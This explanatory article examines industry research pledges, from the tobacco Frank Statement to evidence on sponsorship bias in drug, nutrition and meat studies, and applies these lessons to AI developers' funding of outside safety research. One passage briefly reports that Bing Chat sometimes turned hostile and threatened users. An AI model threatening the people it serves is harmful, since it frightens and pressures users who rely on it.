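# Funding independence of safety researchers as a test of industry research pledges

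## Research pledges and why control of the money matters

A research pledge is a public promise by a company or industry to pay for research into the hazards of its own products. The standard example is the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), which American tobacco companies ran as a newspaper advertisement on 4 January 1954. Press reports had begun to link smoking with lung cancer, and the companies promised to support research into the question. Such promises are hard to judge from outside, because a company can pay for research and still steer it. One way to judge them is to ask whether the researchers are independent enough to reach and publish findings that the company would not like.

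### The Frank Statement

Fourteen companies and trade associations signed the advertisement. They pledged "aid and assistance" to research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", on top of what individual companies already spent. They set up a joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to handle it. They said a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would take charge of the research, and a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry" would advise. The historian Allan Brandt, who testified for the US government in its racketeering case against the companies, said in his *Written Direct* that the advertisement ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities.

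On the same page, the signatories said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" for the claim that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They promised very little about control of the research. The outside scientists were to advise the committee, but the text did not give them the power to choose projects or give the researchers a right to publish.

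The pledge later became a well-known example of delay. In the government's brief to the Supreme Court in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, Katyal, West and colleagues quote a trial court's finding that the companies used the statement to set out an "open question" position, which held that no link to cancer had been proven and more research was needed, and kept to it for more than forty years. In *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, an internal industry memo to the head of its lobbying body, Panzer (1972) described the approach of the previous two decades as "a holding strategy". The companies argued at trial that they had fulfilled the pledge, and they did pay for research for decades, but the court held in 2006 that they had knowingly deceived the public.

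### What a company gains from a pledge

If a company's product is dangerous and the company can fix it, the company does better to learn of the hazard before its customers or a court do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) observes that companies are often the best placed to notice harm from their products, and that the problem sometimes turns out to be small or easy to remedy. But when no remedy would preserve its profits, a company has a reason to hide the harm. Asbestos companies were among the first to see what the fibre did to lungs, because their own employees fell ill, and Exxon had remarkably accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s. According to the paper, these companies kept the findings to themselves.

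A company can gain knowledge quietly from its own laboratory, but a public research pledge also brings goodwill. The records of Hill and Knowlton, the tobacco industry's public relations firm, show this unusually clearly. In December 1953 the heads of the major cigarette companies, all except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response to the cancer studies. As Brandt recounts it, the executives at first wanted a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". John Hill, the firm's head, doubted that a campaign to call the harms unproven would work, since it might look self-interested. He suggested that the industry sponsor new research, and the committee got the word "research" in its name. A memo from the firm that month called the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations", according to PBS's *A Council of War*, and an early assessment of the job began,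 "There is only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it". Hill and Knowlton executives also wrote the Frank Statement. Brandt was a witness for one side in a lawsuit and his reading of these papers is hostile, but they come from the firm's own files.

Companies also benefit from goodwill with governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, an article on the lessons of tobacco control, describes how cigarette companies promoted voluntary agreements that they knew to be ineffective. The agreements helped the companies head off binding rules and gave them more credibility with ministers and officials, as well as easier access to them. A promise to fund science differs from a voluntary agreement on marketing, but it can earn a company the same standing as a responsible partner.

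A research pledge can also delay regulation, because research takes years and a company can answer any call for rules in the meantime by pointing to the work in progress. In the tobacco case, the delay was directly useful to the business. Katyal and colleagues quote a senior Philip Morris executive who explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe similar delays in the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries called for more evidence and used scientific uncertainty to put off rules they expected to be costly.

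### The same words from different motives

A firm that wants an answer and a firm that wants to postpone it can publish the same pledge, because science nearly always has open questions and "more research is needed" is nearly always true. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by printing three pleas for caution with the subject blanked out and asking the reader to guess the source of each. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian bill on AI. Casper and colleagues present the similarity as a warning about how such language gets used. It is equally a reason not to infer motives from language, and they themselves caution that the people who now ask for evidence before regulation are a varied group.

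Private papers can help show whether a pledge was sincere, but they usually surface decades late, if at all, and seldom settle the question alone. In February 1953, eleven months before the Frank Statement, Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. That December, Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown and Williamson, wrote that cancer research could be only half an answer and public relations had to be the other half. He listed "how to handle significantly negative research results" among the roughest problems ahead. The remark alone proves little, since any company would prepare for bad news, but it looks worse given that Hartnett signed the Frank Statement a few weeks later and became the research committee's first chairman. However,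 Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who had represented the industry, said that many of its officials in 1953 thought the charge against cigarettes was unfounded and expected science to clear them, so some of the people behind the pledge may have believed it.

### The idea of the test

Outsiders can often see who controls a company's research, even though they cannot see its motives. A firm that is stalling has reason to keep the control that a firm seeking the truth could safely give up.

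When a company hands control of research money to outsiders, it accepts a risk roughly equal to the chance that the research goes against it multiplied by what publication would then cost. A firm that means to act on the findings loses comparatively little from publication, because it already intended to change the product or warn its customers. It also gains credibility, since people more readily believe a favourable result when the company could not have suppressed an unfavourable one. A firm that means to go on selling the product unchanged loses all the sales that further delay would have brought in. The research money costs both firms the same, but giving up control costs the stalling firm much more, which makes it what economists call a costly signal.

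Brandt testified that before the Plaza meetings, many researchers urged the tobacco companies to give their money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, arguing that the public would believe only an independent assessment. This was good advice if the companies wanted credible knowledge, and it would have spared them from building an organisation. They chose instead to set up a research programme under their own control.

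The argument has weak points. A company that is sure its product is safe will expect almost no chance of a bad result, so it will readily give up control, whether or not it is right and however it would respond to a bad result. A sincere company may also keep more control than a suspicious observer would like, because it needs to protect trade secrets or customers' privacy, or wants studies that its engineers can apply. How much a retained power counts against a company therefore depends on what the company could do with it. A right to check a manuscript for confidential data, for example, is much less useful to a company that wants to stall than a right to stop publication.

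### Sponsors and arm's-length money

A sponsor is whoever provides money or other help, called in-kind support, for a study or programme. In AI research, in-kind support includes free access to a company's models, computing time, mentoring by the company's staff, and API credits, which are prepaid use of the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. This support may not appear in a grant total, but a project can depend on it as heavily as on cash.

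A researcher has a conflict of interest when a tie such as a grant, job or shareholding could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement, whether or not it does. Saying that a researcher has one is therefore not an accusation of misconduct.

Funding is arm's-length when the funder has no say over which researchers get the money, what they find or what they publish. The cigarette companies' funding would have been arm's-length if they had given the money to the National Cancer Institute and left every decision to it. A company that picks its own grantees does not meet the definition, even if it never asks to see a draft.

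### Disclosure and quality are separate matters

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers allow for it but does not remove it, though people often treat disclosure as a cure. The Frank Statement listed its sponsors and their presidents at the foot of the page, so any reader could see who was paying, but the companies still controlled the research.

Failing to disclose industry ties does a separate harm. Casper and colleagues examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article in which seventeen researchers asked that highly committal AI policy meet a high standard of evidence. They report that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose; one was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data firms. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did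 not list them. Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's argument and have an interest in pressing the point, but it is a fair one, since a policymaker might well read the article differently knowing the affiliations. Full disclosure would have helped that reader, though it would not have made the five researchers any more independent of their companies.

Independence is also separate from the quality of the work. In 1956 Alan Rodgman, another R.J. Reynolds scientist, reported on the chemistry of smoke from Camel cigarettes. Critics had objected that earlier studies identified suspect compounds only by the ultraviolet light they absorbed, which was not conclusive. Rodgman answered the objection by isolating the compounds themselves, including a powerful carcinogen. He did this careful work as an employee with no independence, in an internal report, while the company publicly maintained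 that nobody had proved anything. A professor with no ties to anyone, meanwhile, can run a bad study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that researchers who take industry money need not be dishonest or careless, and that a company can bias a field by choosing which honest researchers to support. One has to read a study's methods to know whether it is right. The independence of its funding helps in judging whether unwelcome findings had a fair chance of being looked for and published.

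### AI developers and outside safety research

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Safety research is the study of how these models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test what a model could help a malicious user do, or whether it behaves differently when observed. Others look for training methods that make models do what their developers and users intend, or for ways to detect when they do not. Developers employ many safety researchers, but scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out. The public therefore depends on outside researchers for findings that no developer has cleared.

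Many of those outsiders have taken money from the technology industry. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla that compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. It found that most of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point received funding from such technology companies or worked for them. This finding does not show that the ties changed anyone's results.

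The comparison with tobacco fails in one respect, because outside AI researchers need access to models as well as money. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill investigated smoking by collecting data on the habits of some 40,000 British doctors and tracking who fell ill. They needed no help from a cigarette company. Someone who wants to study a frontier model usually has to go through its developer, because the developer runs the model on its own computers and decides who may use it and on what terms. An ordinary paid account is enough for some experiments, but others require the model's internal workings, a version without its safety filters, or records of how people use it, which only the developer can supply.

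Casper and colleagues note that before 2020 the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems were widely available, and that companies have since become more selective about what they share. Their example is Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them, and outside researchers could not reconstruct those choices. An AI developer can therefore give up all control over a grant and still decide which studies the grantee can carry out, because it controls access to the model.

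## How much sponsorship shifts published results

Who controls research money matters only if that control affects what researchers publish. The best evidence comes from medicine and nutrition, where there are enough studies of the same products to group them by funder and compare how often each group favours the product. Sponsored studies usually favour it more often, which researchers call the funding effect. According to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), there have been hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

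### The Cochrane review of drugs and devices

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. A systematic review uses a stated search method to find all the studies on a question. Lundh and colleagues searched up to 2015 and found 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo, who co-wrote the previous edition. Current guidance on writing trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, still relies on the review's figures.

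| What the review compared | Risk ratio (sponsored against other studies) | 95% interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

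A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50 of every 100 independent studies find that a treatment works, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The 95% interval, which is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.17 to 1.37, or from about 59 to 69 sponsored studies in 100. Because the whole interval is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The same ratio implies a smaller absolute difference where favourable results are rare. If 20 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, it would imply about 25 of every 100 sponsored ones.

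This is a moderate shift. Even if sponsorship caused the whole gap in the worked case, about 50 of the 64 favourable studies would have been favourable anyway. A doctor who learns that a company paid for a trial has reason to trust a favourable result somewhat less, but no reason to dismiss it. The review shows only how often results were favourable. Lundh and colleagues could not combine the nineteen papers on whether sponsored studies report larger benefits, because the papers presented their data too differently.

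The review's figure for harms is the closest to safety research, but it is also the weakest. Its interval is compatible with sponsored studies reporting favourable harms results anywhere from much less often than other studies to almost three times as often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on harms as very low quality, compared with moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013), a summary for family doctors, gives the harms ratio from the review's 2012 edition as 1.87, with an interval of 1.54 to 2.27, based on three papers covering 561 studies. That result was much clearer than the one in the 2017 edition, which drew on four papers.

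A study's results and conclusions agree when its authors' verdict matches its numbers. If the two agreed in 90 of 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that they agreed in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues) found a similar pattern in almost 1,000 systematic reviews, nearly all of drug studies. Reviews whose authors had financial conflicts of interest reported much the same results as other reviews, but their conclusions were favourable about twice as often (risk ratio 1.96, interval 1.23 to 3.13). So part of the funding effect comes from how authors interpret their data, and readers can correct for that part by looking at the numbers themselves.

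The rest of sponsorship's effect is harder to spot. Reviewers commonly grade trials on a risk-of-bias checklist, which covers whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, lost track of many of them, or left out outcomes they had planned to report, among other things. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these items. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. An earlier review of drug research, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), also found that none of the 13 studies that examined methods rated industry work as poorer.

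For individual trials, a reader could not tell from the standard checklist that sponsored studies lean towards the sponsor. Meta-analyses, which combine the numbers from many trials, may be an exception. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues, 2008) scored 39 meta-analyses on a seven-point quality scale. The median was 2.5 for the ten with industry support and 6 for those with non-profit support or none.

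### Reading an odds ratio

The 2003 review reported an odds ratio of 4.05 (interval 2.98 to 5.51) for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. Much of the difference between this figure and Cochrane's 1.27 comes from the choice of measure. Odds are the number of favourable studies divided by the number of unfavourable ones. If 50 of 100 independent studies are favourable, the odds are 1. Multiplying by 4.05 gives about four favourable sponsored studies for each unfavourable one, or 80 in 100. Cochrane's ratio gave 64 in 100 from the same starting point, so the two estimates differ, but by much less than the raw figures appear to.

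Most of the research on hazards reports odds ratios, which its authors often describe as "times more likely". That wording is roughly right when the outcome is rare in both groups, but it overstates the difference when the outcome is common.

### Studies of hazards

Research on whether tobacco smoke or sugary drinks cause harm is closer to AI safety research than drug trials, which mostly test whether a product works. Sponsored and independent results also differ much more in research on harm than in drug trials, though most of the samples are small.

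*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors graded each review's quality without knowing who wrote it or what hypothesis Barnes and Bero were testing. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and 29 of those were by authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for authors with industry ties as for those without. If one in ten independent reviews had found passive smoking harmless, that ratio would mean about nine in ten industry-linked reviews did.

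The odds ratio of 88.4 is imprecise, with an interval from 16.4 to 476.5. But even an odds ratio of 16.4 would raise a probability of one in ten to roughly two in three. The claim that quality made no difference is less well supported. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a later chapter by Bero, gives an odds ratio of 1.5 for quality, with an interval from under 0.1 to 67.5, which is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

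*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk from 1999 to 2003. Two of the researchers judged the conclusions without knowing the sponsors, while a third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. An article critical of a competitor's drink counted as favourable to the article's sponsor. Only 111 articles declared their funding, and the main comparison was between the 24 funded entirely by industry and the 52 with no industry funding. The odds of a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high for the industry-funded articles (confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73).

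In *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, a commentary on the paper, Katan (2007) gives the raw counts for interventional studies, which exposed people or human tissue to the drink. None of the 16 studies that industry paid for was unfavourable, compared with 7 of the other 19. The articles varied too much in approach for Lesser and colleagues to compare their quality, so their paper shows a gap but does not identify its cause.

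*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. It covered 17 reviews with 18 conclusions, because one review reached different conclusions for adults and children. Two researchers who did not know about the reviewers' finances classified the conclusions. Among reviews with a declared conflict of interest, 5 of 6 conclusions were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with 2 of 12 among the other reviews. The risk ratio was 5.00 (confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34).

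The one conflicted review that did find a link had declared a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. The other five had ties to Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, to the sugar company Tate and Lyle, or to trade bodies for sugar and soft drinks, so every review with money from that side of the dispute failed to find a link. However, the sample is small, and its 18 conclusions are not 18 separate judgements, because two of those five reviews had the same first author, as did two of the reviews on the other side.

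A much larger study, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, May 2026), reviewed 500 studies of meat and health published from 2014 to 2023. Of the 78 with declared ties to the meat industry, 54 (69%) reached favourable conclusions about meat, compared with 28 of the 323 (9%) with no ties. Three of the 78 were unfavourable. After adjustment for study design and quality, the odds ratio was 16.4 (interval 7.5 to 35.8). Before adjustment, favourable conclusions were about eight times as common among studies with ties.

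With 500 studies, chance cannot explain a gap this wide, but differences in research questions might explain part of it. Teimouri and colleagues counted findings of higher nutritional value as favourable, alongside findings on disease. If meat producers fund work on protein and iron while public agencies fund work on cancer, the two groups could reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. Adjusting for design and quality would not remove that difference. It would still matter to anyone relying on the literature as a whole, because the sponsors would have influenced which facts it contained.

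Sponsored work may reach favourable findings so much more often in these studies than in the drug trials because researchers picked products already in dispute. Reviews also leave more room for judgement than trials do. A reviewer who wants to avoid a verdict of harm can call the evidence insufficient, which is easy to defend in a field with mixed results.

### Does the money cause the difference?

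All of this evidence is observational, since nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random, so something other than the money could explain at least part of the gap. The researchers also overlap, as Bero co-wrote the passive-smoking study, the 2003 review and the Cochrane review.

One possible explanation is that companies fund the trials most likely to succeed. A late-stage drug trial is expensive (*SPIRIT 2025* cites a median of $21.4 million for industry-funded ones), so a sensible firm pays for one only after earlier work suggests that the drug will succeed. Its trials would then produce favourable results more often even if everyone behaved properly. In a milder version of this, called industrial selection, a sponsor chooses researchers whose honest methods already tend to produce results in its favour.

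Trials that compare two companies' drugs offer a partial check, because the better drug should win no matter which company paid. But Seehusen and Koren report from the 2012 Cochrane edition that these trials were 4.64 times as likely to favour a drug when its own maker was the sponsor as when the rival drug's maker was (interval 2.08 to 10.32). For conclusions, the ratio was 5.90. These figures come from a handful of papers, and each company may have chosen doses or patients that suited its product. Still, two drugs cannot each be better than the other in the same comparison, so good judgement about which drugs to test does not explain the pattern. It explains the passive-smoking reviews even less well, because their authors were interpreting existing research.

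The choice of comparator, the treatment a new drug is tested against, could also produce the gap without any misconduct. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be well run, report its numbers accurately and pass a risk-of-bias check, but it does not show whether the drug beats the best alternative. Sismondo lists other decisions with the same effect, such as which patients to enrol and how long to follow them.

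Comparator choice is therefore a likely route for the funding effect, not evidence against it. The sponsor gets a favourable result because it could choose the question. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks trial authors to state the funder's exact role, which helps readers judge whether the comparison was relevant.

Another objection is that the independent studies are the biased ones. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, and for a hazard the positive finding is that the product does harm. The tobacco industry argued that reviews of passive smoking overstated the danger because studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Bero calls this argument invalid because about 20% of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported results that were not statistically significant, and such studies were published only about two years later than the others. This conclusion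 goes too far, because other null results may still have gone unpublished, and a two-year delay itself biases the evidence available to a reviewer at a given time.

Selective publication affects sponsored work too. The 2003 review found that studies with drug company money were less likely to be published than others, and Sismondo describes how antidepressant trials with positive results were published far more often than those with negative ones. Counting the conclusions of sponsored and independent studies cannot show which group is nearer the truth. That takes later and better evidence. For sugary drinks, Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues point to two large randomised trials in children that supported the link with weight gain. They also observe that independent researchers have prejudices and careers to protect. Lesser and colleagues agree but argue that these biases roughly cancel out over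 time, because one scientist can make a name by defending a theory and another by disproving it. Money from a product's makers pushes in only one direction. The argument is weaker in a field where nearly all independent researchers share an outlook.

Internal documents occasionally show whether a sponsor altered a particular study's result. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies wanted evidence that errors in classifying the subjects had distorted the finding. As Bero recounts, an industry law firm managed a new study in Japan, and an industry consultant published it in 1995 as sole author. Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data and later reported that the published analysis left some of it out and that the full data changed the conclusion. The sponsor's side plainly altered the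 result here, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

### Fields where no effect appears

Some comparisons find no funding effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the plan for a study of general and abdominal surgery, lists 11 earlier studies across surgical specialties. Five found an association with sponsorship and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically.

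The newest null result comes from *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, July 2026), which examined 178 hand surgery trials from five journals. The main outcome was favourable in 46.9% of the industry-funded trials and 37.3% of the unfunded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

But dividing the first percentage by the second gives a ratio of 1.26, almost exactly Cochrane's figure for efficacy. The shares of trials that favoured the tested treatment overall were 65.6% and 49.0%, a ratio of 1.34, matching Cochrane's figure for conclusions. The close match is partly luck, because only 32 of the trials had industry funding. By a rough calculation from the counts, the data on the main outcome would fit any ratio between about 0.8 and 2. A study needs around 200 trials in each group to have a good chance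 of detecting a shift from 50% to 64%, so small studies will often miss an effect of that size. The hand-surgery result is compatible with either no funding effect or an ordinary one, but it is evidence against a gap as large as the one in the meat studies.

### What carries over to AI safety research

The medical figures cannot serve as an estimate for AI, partly because "sponsored" means something different in medicine. Sismondo reports that 70 to 75% of the drug industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, which run trials for a fee. He also reports that companies commonly design and analyse the trials and have the papers drafted. The Cochrane ratio therefore reflects company control at least as much as company money. A grant to a university group that plans and publishes its own work gives the company fewer ways to affect the result, so sponsorship may well have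 a smaller effect.

Sponsorship may still shift results when the sponsor reportedly takes no part in the research. Three of the four industry-funded reviews in the sugary-drinks study stated that the company had no part in selecting or interpreting the evidence. Of the 63 industry-funded meat studies, only three declared an active role for the sponsor in design or analysis, yet 75% were favourable. Nobody checked these statements by the researchers, and the sponsors had presumably chosen whom to fund.

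It is also hard to say which results in AI safety research would favour a sponsor. In a drug trial, the maker wants its drug to outperform the comparator. But a finding that a new AI model can help someone break into computer networks could embarrass the developer and invite regulation, while also advertising how capable the model is. Many safety papers propose a method for training or monitoring models and report how well it works, and the person with most at stake in the answer may be the method's inventor. Counting ties to industry does not solve this problem. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found an industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of papers about language processing, but did not test whether those papers favoured the companies.

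The medical findings are more useful as a guide to where sponsorship might affect AI safety research. AI safety evaluations have a version of the comparator problem, because somebody chooses which attacks to try on a model, how long to keep trying, and which older model to compare it with. A weak set of attacks can make a model look safe in an otherwise careful and honest study. To claim that a model poses little risk, authors must also draw a conclusion from test scores, and sponsored medical studies agreed least with their own data at that step.

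Where several groups test the same model for the same hazard, researchers could measure how funding affects the results much as Lesser and colleagues did in their beverage study. One team would judge whether each report's conclusions are reassuring or alarming without knowing who paid for it, and another would classify the funding without reading the conclusions. The researchers would have to record in-kind support as well as cash, which Lesser and colleagues did not attempt.

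## How funding can bias a field without interference

A sponsor can change what a field reports without altering any study. Researchers honestly disagree about which methods and topics to choose, and some choices suit a given company better than others. If the company decides whose work to expand and which results to make public, the published record can favor it even though every researcher reports exactly what they found. If an outsider asked these researchers whether the company had interfered, each would truthfully say no.

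### Industrial selection in heart medicine

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) coined the term "industrial selection" and illustrated it with anti-arrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats set off most heart attacks, so suppressing them seemed a plausible way to save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed the idea in 1979 but warned that the drugs could make the condition worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. Lown's group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged them by counting deaths, which took years. Other researchers, notably Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more hopeful. They tested whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

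Drug companies looking for academic partners went to Morganroth and Winkle. The manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive", and another that Lown's system for grading patients by risk was unsuitable for research. Researchers who disagreed attended, but the organisers did not have them speak. During the early 1980s the quick measure became the field's default, even among researchers who had no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

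Holman and Bruner argue that the companies picked researchers who already held convenient views, rather than corrupting them with money. Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as in 1978, before he worked with industry, and several industry-funded scientists helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The researchers the companies picked could then publish more, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on the regulator's advisory panels.

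The case involves more than selection, though. The companies cancelled Winkle's contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Nobody asked him to change a result, but colleagues could see that a similar finding might lose them funding. Holman and Bruner also take much of the history from a single book, Moore's *Deadly Medicines* (1995).

### A worked model

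Selection can build up over generations of researchers. Suppose half the researchers in a field use a method that finds harm in 60% of their studies, and the other half use one that finds it in 20%. If everyone publishes equally often, 40% of studies report harm. Then a sponsor pays the second group to do twice as many studies. In each generation, new researchers replace the old ones and learn their method from them in proportion to how much each group published.

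In the first round, the second group produces two studies for every one from the first group, so the share reporting harm is the average of 60%, 20% and 20%, or about 33%. Two-thirds of the next generation of researchers then learn the second group's method. The sponsor doubles those researchers' output too, so they produce four of every five studies, and the share reporting harm falls to 28%. A round later it is about 24%.

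| Round | Researchers using the 20% method | Studies using the 20% method | All studies reporting harm | Unsponsored studies reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sponsorship | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 28% | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 89% | 24% | 28% |

The last column matters for detecting the bias. The extra studies the sponsor pays for report harm 20% of the time in every round. Unsponsored studies report it 40% of the time in round one, a gap of 20 percentage points. By round three the unsponsored figure is only 28%, a gap of 8 points, because most unsponsored researchers have also learned the second method. Comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored studies, such as those behind the Cochrane estimates, would therefore show a shrinking funding effect even as the field's results became more favourable to the sponsor.

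Ending the sponsorship would not undo the change either. If the sponsor left after round three, everyone would again publish at the same rate, but 89% of the next generation would use the second method. The share of studies reporting harm would stay at about 24% until something such as a decisive trial changed people's minds about the method.

The decline is this fast only because the model unrealistically assumes that the whole field turns over each round. If only a tenth of researchers leave each time, the share still falls to 33% at once, because the sponsor's extra studies appear immediately. It then takes about a dozen rounds to reach 28%. The model also doesn't establish which method is right. If the 60% method mostly raises false alarms, the sponsor's money improves the published record, but even then the balance shifts for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

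### Why public money may not correct it

Holman and Bruner's own simulation is more realistic. In it, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment, which is slightly better (it succeeds 50% of the time and the drug 45%). Each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. All of them update their beliefs correctly on their own data and their connected colleagues' data, and funding doesn't influence their judgement. In each round there is a 2% chance that one of them leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. The company gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes its drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

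Even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding lowered the likelihood further. When all the researchers started with the same method, the money had no such effect because the company could not select researchers by method. However, variety in methods also made the group less reliable when no company was involved, since some researchers started with misleading methods.

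Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to their simulation. When it gave grants to the most productive researchers, it made the bias worse, because the company's money had helped the researchers it favoured become productive, and they now received public money as well. When the funder ignored industry-funded trials in judging applicants, its grants made the group much more accurate. Many of the industry-funded researchers in the anti-arrhythmic case held grants from the National Institutes of Health. The simulation does not show how large the effect is in any real field, but it undermines a common defence of sponsored research, that a scientist who also wins competitive public grants must be free of the sponsor's influence.

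### Selective publication and promotion

A sponsor can also leave the research alone but influence which results people see. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models two ways the tobacco industry did this. It publicised independent studies that suited it, and it funded its own studies but published only the favourable ones.

Both tactics rely on chance. Suppose one treatment works 55% of the time and another 50%, and a company wants to hide the difference. It can afford to test the better treatment on 1,000 patients. A single study of all 1,000 has less than one chance in a thousand of showing a success rate below half. If the company instead runs 100 studies of ten patients each, about 26 will show a success rate below half by chance. It can publish those and drop the rest, and all 26 will be accurate reports of properly run experiments. Weatherall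 and colleagues found that splitting the data into the smallest possible studies was always the propagandist's best choice.

The company may not need to run any studies, because small independent studies also produce misleading results by chance. In one version of the model, the propagandist only passes on other people's findings. Simulated scientists share data until they agree on the truth, while policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist. Under many conditions the policymakers became almost certain of the false view. They did better when they listened to more scientists, when the true difference was large, or when each study was big. When policymakers could listen to only a fixed number of scientists, adding more scientists to the field often did not help, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. In 1954 the tobacco industry's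 research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

The model's main weakness is that its policymakers take each result at face value, without asking why the propagandist sent it. A minister who knows that a trade association picked the studies in a briefing can discount them, and Weatherall and colleagues suggest investigating how people might do this. Discounting is harder when the selection is hidden, as it is when a company withholds its own results. For example, Meta employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after Facebook removed certain accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the company has surely tried other measures, yet they know of no published Facebook research on one that failed or backfired. Readers therefore cannot tell how many measures the company tried before the successful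 one.

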